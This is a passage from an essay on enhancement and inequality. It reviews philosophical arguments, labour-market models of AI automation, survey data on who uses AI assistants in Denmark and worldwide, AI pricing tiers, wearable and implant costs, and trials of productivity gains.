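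Bostrom and Sandberg say that enhancement can have positive externalities, which are benefits to people who took no part in the choice or purchase. An enhanced person who solves a problem for society, for example, also helps people who are not enhanced. Bostrom and Sandberg add that small gains may matter, citing an estimate that one extra IQ point raises income by 2.1% for men and 3.6% for women. But the estimate compares individuals within one population. Some of a cleverer applicant's extra income comes from getting a job that would otherwise have gone to someone else, and that part of the gain would disappear if everyone's IQ rose equally.

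The size of the spillover depends on what people do with the enhancement. Veit reports that traders, as well as students and academics, use smart drugs. A researcher who finds a vaccine sooner helps millions of strangers, while a trader who reacts sooner mostly takes a profit that another trader would have made. Even useful inventions such as vaccines help the poor only if the poor can get them, so access matters for the inventions as well as for the enhancement.

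Veit also doubts that the enhanced would oppress everyone else, because discrimination requires knowing who is enhanced, and most cognitive enhancements don't show. But an employer who hires the best performers would favour enhanced applicants without knowing they were enhanced. Bailey answers the fear of domination by arguing that slavery and aristocracy flourished when nobody was enhanced, and retreated because political ideals changed while human biology stayed the same. Liberal law already applies equally to brilliant and stupid people, and it could apply equally to enhanced and unenhanced ones. This is a good reason to doubt that enhancement must end legal equality, but a weaker answer to Bognar's concern that wealth and power entrench themselves, since that already happens under equal laws.

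### Schools, coffee and prohibition

Veit first argues that the ban proposed in the third premise would be inconsistent with how society treats other advantages. Children from richer families get better schooling, and the benefits build up over their lives. Society responds with measures such as affirmative action and leaves the good schools open. He sees no reason to treat enhancement differently, or to allow coffee and meditation while banning modafinil. The comparison shows that unequal access alone doesn't justify a ban, but not that the inequality is acceptable. Many people think unequal schooling is unjust, and governments pay for free schools partly to reduce that inequality. An enhancement that people could only buy privately would resemble a school system with no free schools.

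Veit also argues that a ban would not eliminate enhancement. When the United States prohibited alcohol, illegal sellers supplied it, and he expects the same with enhancements. Drawing on Bostrom and Sandberg, he argues that a black market would raise prices and could leave access more unequal than a free market would. People could also travel to countries without a ban. The authorities would struggle to detect many enhancements or to decide on a punishment, and Veit asks whether they would force offenders to have brain surgery.

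This argument is most convincing for pills, which are easy to smuggle. It is weaker for implants, which need a surgical team, and for frontier AI models, which run in large data centres whose owners a government can identify. Illegal copies would still be a problem for AI models that people can download and run themselves.

### If the best version stays expensive or comes late

Enhancement could help poorer people even if they could never afford the best version. Suppose the newest version of a tool raises income by 30% and an older, affordable one raises it by 20%. A family earning 200 buys the newest and reaches 260, and a family earning 100 buys the older one and reaches 120. The poorer family is 20 better off, and spillovers from invention would add to that gain whether or not the family owned the tool. But the ratio between the two incomes rises from 2 to about 2.2 and the absolute gap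 from 100 to 140, so defenders could no longer claim that enhancement narrows the gap.

The claim that the weakest gain most could also hold if the cheap version did everything a weaker performer needed. A basic pair of glasses lets someone read as well as an expensive pair, but an owner who pays for more of an AI agent's time can get more work out of it. The high price of the best version therefore matters little for enhancements like glasses, whose benefit has a limit, and a great deal for those whose benefit keeps growing with spending.

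Critics reply that even a short delay can do lasting harm. In the earlier example of two families, a four-year delay permanently raised the ratio between their incomes when the tool made income grow faster. Delay can also do lasting harm when people get only one chance, since a pupil whose family can't afford an AI tutor until four years after other families may by then have sat the exams that decide university places.

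Low prices don't prevent delay either. Lecture slides by economist Kevin Bryan show that hybrid corn spread across the American corn belt in stages between 1930 and 1960. They also cite Skinner and Staiger's finding that heart-attack patients are more likely to survive for a year at hospitals that quickly adopt effective treatments such as aspirin and beta blockers. Fast-adopting hospitals may be better in other ways, so the treatments may not explain the whole difference. Aspirin costs almost nothing, yet some hospitals were slow to adopt it, and the patients who died there didn't benefit from its later spread.

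In *Justice in the Diffusion of Innovation*, Buchanan, Cole and Keohane argue that powerful innovations create opportunities for domination and exclusion when they reach only some people. They propose a new international body to reduce this problem. Sparrow doubts that wider access would be enough where enhancements quickly go out of date. He thinks people might rationally prefer to prohibit enhancements whose competitive harm outweighs their other benefits, to avoid what he calls an "enhanced rat race".

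If early buyers pay for development, making the rich wait too could leave the poor waiting longer. That gives defenders a reason to accept a delay for the poor when a drug or device gets cheaper after the first sales. The reason is much weaker for implant surgery, because early patients would pay mainly for skilled labour that stays expensive.

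## The case that equal access would not be enough

Some critics see a larger problem than who gets an enhancement, when, and at what price. They think it would remain even if everyone got the same enhancement on the same day. Economic critics expect enhancement to put many people out of work. Others think most of the world needs ordinary medical care first, or that each upgrade would change what counts as a normal body or mind.

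### One worker doing the work of several

In the Hastings Center essay *Cognition Enhancement and Technological Unemployment* (2015), Michele Loi disputed the claim by Buchanan, Sandberg and others that enhancements wouldn't add to injustice if they were cheap and open to all. He pointed to computers, which became cheap very quickly but, in his account, widened inequality. He said they made creative and highly specialised people more productive, took over routine office tasks, and pushed many middle-skilled workers into low-paid jobs such as cleaning, cooking and home care.

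Loi thinks cheap cognitive enhancement could let one highly skilled person do work that used to take several, so employers would need fewer people. Those who lost their jobs would find good new ones only if higher productivity made the economy grow. But growth could stall, because people who had lost good wages would buy less. Many would end up in jobs where enhancement added little to their pay, even though they had it too.

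Something like the opening step already happens in software. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites reports that the AI agent Devin lets one senior engineer do the work of a five-person team. Whether the other four lose their jobs depends on how much more software customers buy when it gets cheaper. Economists measure this by the elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage rise in sales when the price falls by 1%. If the price falls to a fifth and the elasticity is 0.5, sales slightly more than double and the firm needs only about two of the five engineers. At an elasticity of 1 the firm needs all five, and at 1.5 it needs about 11.

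Bessen (2019), in *Automation and Jobs*, found in two centuries of data on the American textile, steel and car industries that automation at first increased employment, because people bought much more as prices fell. Once people had about as much cloth, steel and cars as they wanted, further automation cut jobs. Loi's argument therefore holds for products people already have enough of, but not for those they would buy much more of at a lower price.

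The calculation assumes that enhanced humans do the extra work, but AI agents can take some of it. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates AI workers competing with humans for jobs. At an elasticity of 1.5, human unemployment still rose by 7.2 percentage points. At elasticities of 4 and 8, it rose by only 0.7 and 0.3 points, because firms grew enough to employ both humans and AI workers.

Displaced workers might also move into new kinds of work. *Cheaper AI, More Informality* (2026) cites research showing that most current American employment is in occupations that didn't exist in 1940. But Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas cite a finding that displacement has intensified over the past four decades, while new work has not always kept pace. New occupations also don't necessarily help the people who lost the old ones, because they may appear too late in those workers' lives to be of much use.

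Loi's claim that falling demand could stall growth seems to need an explanation of why employers would let it happen, since they would lose customers too. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas offer one. Suppose that a worker costs 100 and AI does the same job for 30, saving the firm 70. The dismissed worker recovers 30 of the lost wages from a new job or benefits, and spends half of any income on the industry's products. The industry then loses 35 in sales, but if ten equal firms share the market, the firm that dismissed the worker loses only 3.5. In the model, each further job is harder to automate, so the firm continues until the added cost of automating the next job reaches 66.5 (70 − 3.5). If the ten firms could act together, they would stop at 35 (70 − 35). Competing firms therefore automate 1.9 times as much as would be best for their own profits. They do so even if they foresee the result,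 because each firm earns more by automating regardless of what the others do.

The basic model fixes output, so firms can't sell more by producing more cheaply, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that the excess remains when they relax this assumption. The result depends more on displaced workers not recovering all their lost wages, because if they did, there would be no lost sales and no excess. The model explains why firms wouldn't stop the kind of slump Loi describes, but it doesn't show that one will start.

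So far, payroll records show no such slump. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, followed millions of American workers up to June 2026 and found no widespread displacement. Employment in their sample had grown by about 6% since November 2022, and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with that of their age group in less exposed ones. This was mostly because firms hired fewer beginners, not because they dismissed more. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment held steady or rose where they use it to support their own work. Atkinson and Yamco (2026), in *Young Workers’ Employment Drops in Occupations with High AI Exposure*, a Federal Reserve study, also found a link between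 exposure and falling employment only among the young.

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors don't claim that AI caused the shortfall, which shrinks when they account for education and partly follows trends that began before ChatGPT. If AI did cause it, the people losing out are different from those Loi expected, and many are graduates starting careers in fields such as software development. The gap he expected could still open later, because people usually become experts by starting in beginners' jobs.

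Loi doesn't propose cheaper enhancement as the solution. In a longer article, *Technological unemployment and human disenhancement* (2015), he uses "disenhancement" for technology that worsens people's abilities and expectations, and concludes that current innovation in computing is morally objectionable because it disenhances more people than it enhances. John Danaher, a legal scholar who reviewed the article for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, reports that Loi considers a universal basic income and biomedical enhancement to make up for the harm. Danaher objects that Loi shows only that many people's lives may get worse, not that they lose abilities. He adds that having no job can be good for people if society shares the gains from technology widely.

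Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think a basic income would protect living standards but leave firms with the same reason to automate. They want a tax on each automated task equal to the sales other firms lose, which is 31.5 in the example. The revenue could pay for retraining.

### Basic care before enhancement

In *Cognitive sovereignty and neuro-justice*, Chiara Saracini (2026), a neuroscientist working in Chile, argues that societies should spend money on "restoring" the many before "boosting" the few. She observes that debate in rich countries is about the freedom to enhance a healthy brain, while many patients in Africa, Latin America and parts of Asia can't get basic neurological care or rehabilitation. Restoring people first is part of what she calls "neuro-justice", a fair distribution of the benefits of brain technology that also protects people's control over their own minds.

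A subsidy for enhancement would do little for the people she has in mind. If it cut the price of a headset from $1,000 to $100, a family without a doctor would still have better uses for $100, and most of the subsidy would go to people who were already healthy and fairly well off.

Free headsets might still benefit some people more than others, because developers calibrate most neurotechnology on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Saracini notes that poverty and early adversity are associated with differences in brain areas involved in planning and emotional control, so a device calibrated on people who never experienced either may work badly for those who did. The rehabilitation devices she wants to put first would have the same flaw, so her programme also needs brain data from poorer countries. She worries about who would control that data, because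 she thinks large technology companies already extract data from countries with weak regulation and use it to train AI deployed elsewhere. For the same reason, she wants poorer countries to build their own neurotechnology.

Saracini also doubts that access to some AI products is a benefit. She argues that platforms that adapt to each user can steer attention, emotion and decisions without acting directly on the brain. Equal access to these platforms would spread the harm more evenly.

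Her paper is an opinion piece, and it doesn't compare what a given sum would achieve in a clinic and in an enhancement programme. The priority she proposes is easiest to defend for public money, where one budget pays for both. It is harder to defend for a company in California that would not otherwise spend its money on clinics in Chile. The cost argument also doesn't apply equally to every technology. For example, a phone-based AI assistant that helped a nurse in a rural clinic would both enhance the nurse and improve basic care.

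*Effects of Increases in IQ in India* (Lutter, Colson and Cooke, 2017) gives some support for starting with basics. Lutter and colleagues used structured expert judgment, a method for combining specialists' estimates, to work out how much a rise in IQ would add to earnings in India. They concluded that large-scale measures that effectively raised IQ would bring substantial economic benefits. Many health programmes for infants and young children are thought to raise IQ, and if they do, ordinary child health care is already a form of cognitive enhancement.

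Indian specialists in child development take a similar view of what enhancement should be. *Cognitive Enhancement and Social Mobility* (Dasgupta, Lockwood Estrin and colleagues, 2022) draws on interviews in English and Hindi with seven Indian experts in fields such as bioethics, child development and teaching. Two researchers separately identified themes in the first four transcripts, agreed on a list and applied it to all seven.

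The experts understood cognitive enhancement as a child's all-round development, including self-awareness and social skills. They knew of no equivalent term in local languages, but offered Hindi phrases for becoming fast or smart. All agreed that education enhances cognition, and they also counted training in problem-solving and decision-making. Four of the seven included mindfulness and yoga. They were sceptical of drugs and brain stimulation, partly for lack of evidence and partly because parents might see a pill as a "quick fix". One asked whether people really thought medical technology could repair a social problem.

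The experts expected educated parents with money to seek enhancement for their children, and poor parents to think first about food. They also worried about parents pushing children to perform beyond their natural capacity, and doubted that a parent's consent was enough.

The people Dasgupta and colleagues interviewed, who work on poor children's development, challenged the idea that drugs could equalise opportunities for those children. They would rather have good schools and long-term work on the causes of disadvantage. Seven interviews can't represent Indian opinion, though, and none were with parents or children. The interviews also took place before AI chatbots became common.

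### When the standard of normal rises

Gregor Wolbring, a disability scholar at the University of Calgary, uses "ableism" to mean treating certain abilities as essential and their absence as a defect. Until now, societies have taken what human bodies typically do as the standard. Wolbring (2008), in *The Politics of Ableism*, predicts that enhancement will raise that standard, so that people who can't afford upgrades or don't want them become a new class, the "techno-poor disabled". Billions of people now considered able would then count as disabled, even though their bodies hadn't changed.

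James Hughes, an enthusiast for enhancement, describes the same process in *Defining Disability in an Age of Enhancement* (IEET, 2010). He points out that illiteracy, now a serious disadvantage, was the norm until the last century.

A rising standard could hurt people who stay unenhanced, even though their abilities haven't changed. Suppose that scores on an ability test follow a bell curve with an average of 100, as on an IQ scale, and that employers hire the top half of applicants. If 80% of people then take an enhancement that adds 15 points, the score needed to be hired rises from 100 to about 112. Only 21% of the unenhanced would reach it, down from 50% before.

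Free access to enhancement wouldn't prevent inequality, because some people would still be unable to use it or would refuse it. Wolbring wore artificial legs while he studied for his doctorate, but said in a 2011 lecture, *The Realpolitik of Ableism*, that they were now mostly for teddy bears. The lecture also describes a *Nature* survey of 1,427 people about drugs that improve thinking. Most wanted to restrict the drugs for healthy children under 16, but a third of that group said they would feel pressure to give them to their own children if classmates took them.

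Other disability scholars fear that devices will replace changes to the environment. Bariffi (2026), in *Mind, machine, and the law*, contrasts the medical model of disability, which treats the person's body as the problem, with the social model, which blames barriers such as a building without a ramp. *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* collects experts' worries that these robots could narrow the range of bodies people accept, put pressure on disabled people to wear them and distract from accessibility standards. A city that gave every wheelchair user a free exoskeleton might stop building ramps, which would leave anyone who couldn't wear an exoskeleton worse off.

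Wolbring offers little evidence on how often enhancements become compulsory, and many never do. Coffee helps people stay alert, but nobody regards those who don't drink it as impaired. Reading became a requirement because institutions reorganised around it, and an AI assistant could follow the same path if offices, schools and shops stopped serving people who didn't have one. Even then, the benefits might outweigh the harm. Few people would give up mass literacy to spare those who can't read, though many would want more help for them.

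Wolbring proposes a new field of research, ability studies, to examine which abilities societies reward and who is disadvantaged as a result. He also wants policy makers to protect diversity of ability as they protect other kinds of diversity, but he doesn't ask for a ban on enhancement. Bariffi wants law and design to aim at inclusion, with informed consent and support for disabled people to make their own decisions. Both aims depend on a right to refuse enhancement and on devices that fit more people.

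### Why access still matters

None of these critics has shown that access is unimportant, and most don't try to. Loi calls price "not the only, or the most important, issue", which implies that it is still an issue. A displaced engineer who can't afford good AI tools will also find it harder to get another job than one who can. Saracini mainly demands access to treatment that people in rich countries take for granted. The Indian experts wanted methods that families could use cheaply at home, perhaps on a smartphone, and one thought that reaching poorer families through frontline workers would achieve "something significant". Bariffi lists unequal access among the harms of commercial neurotechnology.

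A subsidy would work for those of Wolbring's techno-poor who just lack the money, but it could make things worse for the rest. In the test example, if half the population had the enhancement, 31% of the unenhanced would still reach the top half and get a job. If 80% had it, there would be fewer unenhanced people, but their chance of a job would fall to 21%. A government that paid for wider access would therefore have more reason to protect the remaining non-users, for example by keeping a tax office's telephone line open after most people had switched to an AI assistant.

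## How fast access spreads: evidence on prices, adoption and devices

Critics and defenders of paid enhancement disagree about how long poorer people will have to wait for each new version. AI assistants provide the best evidence so far because many healthy people already use them.

### Who uses AI assistants

The most detailed evidence comes from Denmark. In *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) invited 100,000 workers to take a survey. The workers came from 11 occupations in which a chatbot could save time on at least one task, including accounting, teaching and software development. About 18,000 answered between November 2023 and January 2024, and the researchers linked their answers to official records of pay, wealth and schooling. A year after ChatGPT's release, 41% had used it for work, ranging from 65% of marketing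 professionals to 12% of financial advisers.

Among workers of the same occupation, sex, age and experience, those who earned twice as much were only about 6 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT for work. Wealth made almost no difference among comparable workers, and neither years of schooling nor school grades predicted use within an occupation. Lack of money therefore kept few of these workers from using ChatGPT, as one would expect of a product with a free version. But the survey covered office workers and teachers in a rich country, and left out cleaners and drivers.

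The workers named their employers' restrictions and their own need for training as the main obstacles. The researchers also told a randomly chosen group how much time ChatGPT could save on their tasks, but this didn't change how much they used it.

Comparisons across whole populations show larger differences by income. *The Household Impact of Generative AI* (2026) uses web browsing records and finds that households with incomes above $200,000 were substantially more likely than others to have used ChatGPT. In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), a survey of South Korean workers, 63.5% had used generative AI and 51.8% had used it for work, and use rose with income and education. According to the study, high earners use it more because they tend to have office jobs, where the technology is most useful. That would fit the Danish result, since income matters less among people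 in the same job. It also means that cheaper subscriptions would do little for a warehouse worker who has no use for an AI assistant at work.

Education may matter more elsewhere than it did in Denmark. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026) draws on face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries in 2024. It reports that younger, more educated and male workers were consistently more likely to use generative AI than others in the same occupation. The gap between men and women was concentrated in the occupations where AI could do the most.

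In Denmark, women were 16 percentage points less likely than men in the same occupation to have used ChatGPT for work, and 12 points less likely than male colleagues at the same workplace with similar tasks. The gap in overall use has since closed, at least on ChatGPT. Users with typically feminine first names made up 37% of those whose names researchers could classify in January 2024 and 52% in July 2025, according to *How people are using ChatGPT*, OpenAI's summary of a working paper. That paper, *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), is by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming. It covers use of the consumer plans from the launch in November 2022 to July 2025, by which time ChatGPT had reached about 10% of the world's adults.

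These figures are compatible with the Danish ones because about 70% of consumer use was unrelated to work. Women could use ChatGPT as much as men overall and still use it less in their jobs, where it is more likely to affect pay. A World Bank blog post on the paper adds that educated people in highly paid professional and technical jobs were much more likely than others to use ChatGPT for work.

Employers have a large influence on chatbot use at work. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) reports a second survey, from late 2024, with about 25,000 responses from workers in the same 11 occupations, covering all chatbots. Where employers didn't encourage the tools, 47% of workers had used one for work and 8% did so daily. Where employers did, 83% had used one and 21% did so daily, and the gap between men and women was 5 percentage points instead of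 12. Encouragement wasn't random, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of firms that give it. But firms' age, size, productivity and other recorded characteristics explained only 1.3% of the variation in encouragement within occupations. Two similar accountants could therefore have very different access to AI because they work for different firms.

### Rich and poor countries

Microsoft estimates the share of working-age people in each country who use generative AI from usage data on its own products, adjusted for internet access, population and Microsoft's share of devices. Its report *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) found that the worldwide share rose from 16.3% to 17.8% in the first quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 70.1%, and the United States came 21st with 31.3%. *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026), also from Microsoft,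 put the share at 27.5% in the Global North, roughly the world's richer countries, and 15.4% in the Global South.

The next quarter's figures were 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), a Chinese news report on Microsoft's estimates. The report describes the gap as widening, and it did grow from 12.1 to 12.6 percentage points. However, the ratio of the North's rate to the South's fell very slightly, from 1.79 to 1.78.

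The South gained 0.8 points in the quarter. At that pace, it would take almost four years to get to where the North already was. This is only a rough estimate, because one quarter is a weak basis for a forecast and adoption rarely rises at a steady pace.

Such estimates also depend heavily on the definition of use. Microsoft put South Korea at 40.6% in the second quarter, well below the 63.5% in the Korean survey. The survey asked workers whether they had ever used generative AI, while Microsoft counted current users among everyone of working age.

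OpenAI's figures look more favourable to poorer countries. By May 2025, ChatGPT use was growing more than four times as fast in the lowest-income countries as in the highest-income ones. *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (OpenAI, June 2026) again reported the fastest growth in countries with low scores on the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy. These growth rates are relative to each group's starting point, so the gap in use can widen even while poorer countries grow faster, and both companies' data can be right. For example, if use rose from 1% to 5% of adults in a poor country and from 20% to 40% in a rich one, use would have grown much faster in the poor country, but the gap would have widened from 19 percentage points to 35.

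A free plan is of no use to someone without electricity or an internet connection. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimated in 2025 that nearly four billion people lacked the basics needed to use AI. It also found lower use in countries such as Malawi and Laos, where most people speak languages with little digital text, even after adjusting for income and internet access. Microsoft attributed faster adoption in Asia in early 2026 partly to better performance in Asian languages. The World Bank's *The AI wave is global. Readiness is not*, from October 2026, lists weak electricity supply, connectivity, data, skills and management as obstacles, and recommends affordable "small AI" built for particular tasks and local languages.

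These obstacles matter to inequality between countries even if every model is free. Anthropic, which publishes an index of how people use its Claude models, warned in September 2025 that the benefits of AI might concentrate in already rich regions, which could reverse the recent tendency of poorer economies to grow faster than richer ones. Anthropic based the warning on patterns of Claude use when the model was especially popular with programmers, so it may exaggerate the gap for AI as a whole.

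### Using it and using it well

User counts don't distinguish someone who once asked for a recipe from someone who runs several agents all day. In the first Danish survey, more than half of the workers had used ChatGPT, but only 16% had used it for a core job task in the previous two weeks.

In the second survey, users estimated that chatbots saved them an average of 2.8% of their working hours, or about one hour in a 37-hour week. The estimated saving was 6.8% for marketing professionals whose employers encouraged use and 0.6% for teachers whose schools didn't. Both groups had access to the same free chatbot, yet their estimated time savings differed more than tenfold.

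Humlum and Vestergaard also used the survey to test one link in the feedback argument, that early users go on to earn more. They compared the monthly pay of users and non-users before and after ChatGPT's release, up to June 2024. After a year and a half, they found no effect on earnings and could rule out an average effect larger than 1%. They estimated that only 3% to 7% of workers' productivity gains led to higher pay. However, the chatbots of that period were much weaker than the agents of late 2026, and promotions can take longer than 18 months.

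*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent evidence on the quality of use by comparing American adults with Anthropic's staff. Among adults who used AI at work, 26% said it cut the time for a suitable task by at least three-quarters, compared with 59% of Anthropic staff. Staff have early access to strong models and a lot of practice with them, but many also write software, a task at which AI is unusually good, and the comparison can't separate these causes. Both groups also estimated their own savings, and people who build a product may overrate it.

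Practice may narrow some of these differences. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than at the start and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The calculation left out people who sent no messages for 28 days after creating an account, so it describes those who kept using the service. It also doesn't show whether poorer users learn as quickly as richer ones.

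### Free, paid and very expensive AI

In mid-2026, OpenAI offered individuals four ChatGPT plans: Free, Go, Plus and Pro. They have differed mainly in how much people can use the strongest models and agents. A free user who asks three questions a day may hardly notice the limit, but running an agent through the night requires a paid plan.

Most ChatGPT users don't pay for it. In the first Danish survey, which covered workers in occupations well suited to ChatGPT, 34% had used it in the previous two weeks and 7% had a Plus subscription, which suggests that about one recent user in five was paying. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that only about 5% of ChatGPT's users worldwide were paying subscribers. Employers pay for some people's access to chatbots, and in the second Danish survey 38% of firms had their own.

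Competition has made models close to the frontier much cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026), which tests AI models, reported in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* that Google's new model ranked third overall and, as a coding agent, performed about as well as two of Anthropic's best models at roughly half the cost per task. The Rundown AI (2026), in *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights*, described an even cheaper model that anyone can download. On Amazon's coding test, Ergo passed 65% of tasks and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85%, but Ergo cost a tenth as much.

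A user with a small budget could try Ergo first on every task and send only its failures to Opus 5.5. If an attempt costs 1 with Opus 5.5 and 0.1 with Ergo, this would cost 0.45 a task on average (0.1 + 0.35 × 1), less than half the price of using Opus 5.5 for everything. This works for code, where an automatic test can detect a failure, but a tenant who asks a cheap model about a lease may not find out that the answer was wrong.

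But the most intensive use has become extremely expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) reported that the company's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, as much as a year of the $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro subscription cost in 2025. The comparison overstates the difference, because subscribers often get more computing than the same money would buy at list prices, and OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models. Even so, few people outside such companies could spend that much, and doing so only makes sense for very valuable work.

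The price of any given ability is falling, but the amount a person can usefully spend is rising because agents can work for longer and in larger numbers. The gap is closing quickly for people who want help with a letter or a tax form, but money can still buy a growing lead for software firms, research groups and others that compete by running many agents at once.

Money doesn't always buy access to the newest models. When Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis's index in October 2026, only selected users could get it. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) put it nine points above its predecessor. Such a head start may last only weeks, and it matters mainly to people who can turn those weeks into a patent, a trade or a finished product. Employees of AI companies have the longest head start, because they use models before anyone outside does.

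Some researchers expect even basic access to shrink. Crowcroft, Sofia and colleagues (2025) argue in *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* that demand for AI will outgrow the supply of energy and network capacity, and that companies will respond with more expensive tiers, usage limits and regional restrictions. In their example, 1.47 billion smartphone users each generate 60 AI requests a second through their apps at peak times, for a total of 88 billion a second. That total depends almost entirely on the assumed rate. At one request a minute per user, it would be about 25 million a second. Cheaper models also need less energy and computing for each request. But the paper does identify a real difference between AI and most software, which costs its maker almost nothing when one more person uses it. Every AI answer uses electricity and computing time, so a free plan lasts only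 as long as advertising, subscribers, investors or a government pay for it.

### Headsets, exoskeletons and implants

Prices of wearable devices vary more than those of chatbots. In 2024, Meta launched the Quest 3S headset at $299 and Apple launched the Vision Pro headset at $3,499. Meta's Ray-Ban Display glasses, which put a small screen in front of one eye, went on sale in the United States in 2025 at $799. The $10,000 that McGill and colleagues projected for Orion was for glasses that overlay images on a much wider view. A cheaper, less capable version can therefore go on sale while the full version is still a prototype.

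McGill and colleagues expect companies to subsidise headsets and recover the money by using wearers' data and influencing what they see and buy. A poorer wearer might then get the same device as a richer one, but with more advertising and less privacy.

Powered exoskeletons for healthy hikers, which add some force at the hip, sold for roughly $1,000 to $2,000 in 2025. Medical exoskeletons that let paralysed people stand and walk cost much more, partly because they sell in small numbers and have to support the whole body safely. In 2024 Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older and some disabled people, set its payment for one model at about $91,000.

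Brain implants aren't on general sale. Surgeons have implanted deep brain stimulators, which send pulses into the brain to control symptoms, in well over 100,000 people, mostly to treat Parkinson's disease. Insurers or public health systems usually pay. Far fewer people, including about 30 in Neuralink's research, have an implant that turns their thoughts into commands. Almost all of them got it because they had a serious disability and met a trial's criteria, and they usually had to live within reach of one of a few hospitals. There is therefore no evidence yet on how quickly implants would spread among healthy buyers, so any estimate has to rely on older medical technologies.

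### Mobile phones and IVF

In the early 1980s, Motorola's first handheld mobile phone cost almost $4,000. By the mid-2010s, the world had about as many mobile subscriptions as people. In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and transfer the embryo to the womb, produced its first baby in 1978. A single cycle still usually costs more than $10,000 in the United States, and many patients need several. Many more people can use IVF in countries where public health systems pay for it.

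Demand explains part of the difference. Almost everyone can use a phone, and each new owner makes other phones more useful. Only people who have trouble conceiving, or need help for other reasons, want IVF. But a small market doesn't fully explain the price, since millions of people have wanted IVF and clinics have had more than four decades to make it cheaper.

How each one is produced matters more. A factory can make another million phones with little extra labour, and each generation of chips does more for the same money. IVF requires drugs, monitoring, egg collection and laboratory work by trained staff in every cycle. Better laboratories have raised success rates but haven't removed much of that work. Both cases fit Anders Sandberg's expectation that devices get cheaper while services don't.

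Phones also suited people with little money, who could buy a few minutes of prepaid credit at a time, get a cheap second-hand handset, or share a phone with their family. IVF can't be bought in such small amounts, and a cycle that doesn't lead to pregnancy costs about as much as one that does.

On most of these points, AI assistants resemble phones. They need no specialist to install them, people can use them in tiny amounts, and each year's model is cheap by the next. The main difference is their running costs, since heavy use will always cost more than light use. Glasses and headsets should also follow the path of phones if people want to wear them, which isn't yet clear. Implants resemble IVF because each person needs surgery, monitoring and possibly repeat operations. Robots could eventually do part of the surgery, as Neuralink's already does when it inserts the electrodes, but patients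 will still need a hospital and follow-up care.

Even phones didn't reach everyone equally. Basic handsets for calls and texts spread years before smartphones with good data connections, and people need a smartphone to use an AI assistant. A count of phone subscriptions would have shown the gap in phone access narrowing while a new gap in smartphone access was opening.

### Measuring the delay

The existing studies can't show whether poorer people's wait for each improvement is getting longer or shorter. In PsyPost's *New research reveals staggering gender gap in ChatGPT adoption*, Humlum described the first Danish results as short-run effects that "could narrow or widen over time". OpenAI published growth rates but not the level of use each group started from, and Microsoft's estimates don't separate rich people from poor people within a country. Neither company reports how much each income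 group uses the strongest models.

Research on inequality has also relied more on argument than on measurement. *The impacts of artificial intelligence on environmental sustainability and human well-being* (Luna Carmeno, Domingos and O'Neill, 2026) reviewed 768 studies of AI's effects on human well-being, most published before 2025. It found that 54% of the studies were conceptual and only 28% quantitative. Most of the studies that dealt with inequality predicted that AI would make it worse.

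A better study would follow the same people for several years, as the Danish records allow, and include low-paid occupations and poorer countries. It would record which model and plan each person used, how much they used it, who paid, and what happened to their earnings. Researchers could choose a level of AI ability, such as reliably completing a day's programming work, and measure how much later the poorest fifth of households began using AI at that level than the richest fifth did. They would repeat this for each new level. If the delay shrank from, say, three years to one, the defenders' account of diffusion would look right for AI assistants. If it grew, or if the poorest fifth reached each level but could afford only a few hours of use a month, the feedback argument would be much stronger.

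## Who gains most from the same tool: evidence from trials

Even if everyone had the same AI tool, some people would gain more from it than others. Defenders of enhancement expect the weakest performers to gain most, while Loury expects AI to favour people who already have good judgment. Researchers can test both expectations by giving a tool to randomly chosen members of a group and comparing how much the strong and weak performers gain.

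### Trials in which weaker performers gained most

In 2023 the economists Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang ran one of the first such trials of ChatGPT. They paid 444 college-educated professionals to write short pieces of the kind their jobs required, such as press releases and reports, and gave half of them ChatGPT for the second piece. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, report that quality improved by about 0.45 standard deviations, enough to move an average writer ahead of about two-thirds of those without ChatGPT. ChatGPT users also finished much faster, and the people who had done worst on the first piece improved most. About two-thirds of the users said they had submitted ChatGPT's answer without editing it, so the gap between weaker and stronger writers narrowed largely because the same software wrote much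 of the text. Each piece took half an hour or less and needed no knowledge of a particular employer, so the trial is weak evidence about a year of real work.

For *Generative AI at Work* (2023; final version 2025), Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond followed 5,172 customer-support agents at a company that sells business software. An assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-3 read each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, and less skilled and less experienced agents resolved 30% more. The best agents worked slightly faster, but the quality of their conversations fell a little. Agents with two months on the job did as well with the assistant as agents with more than six months did without it.

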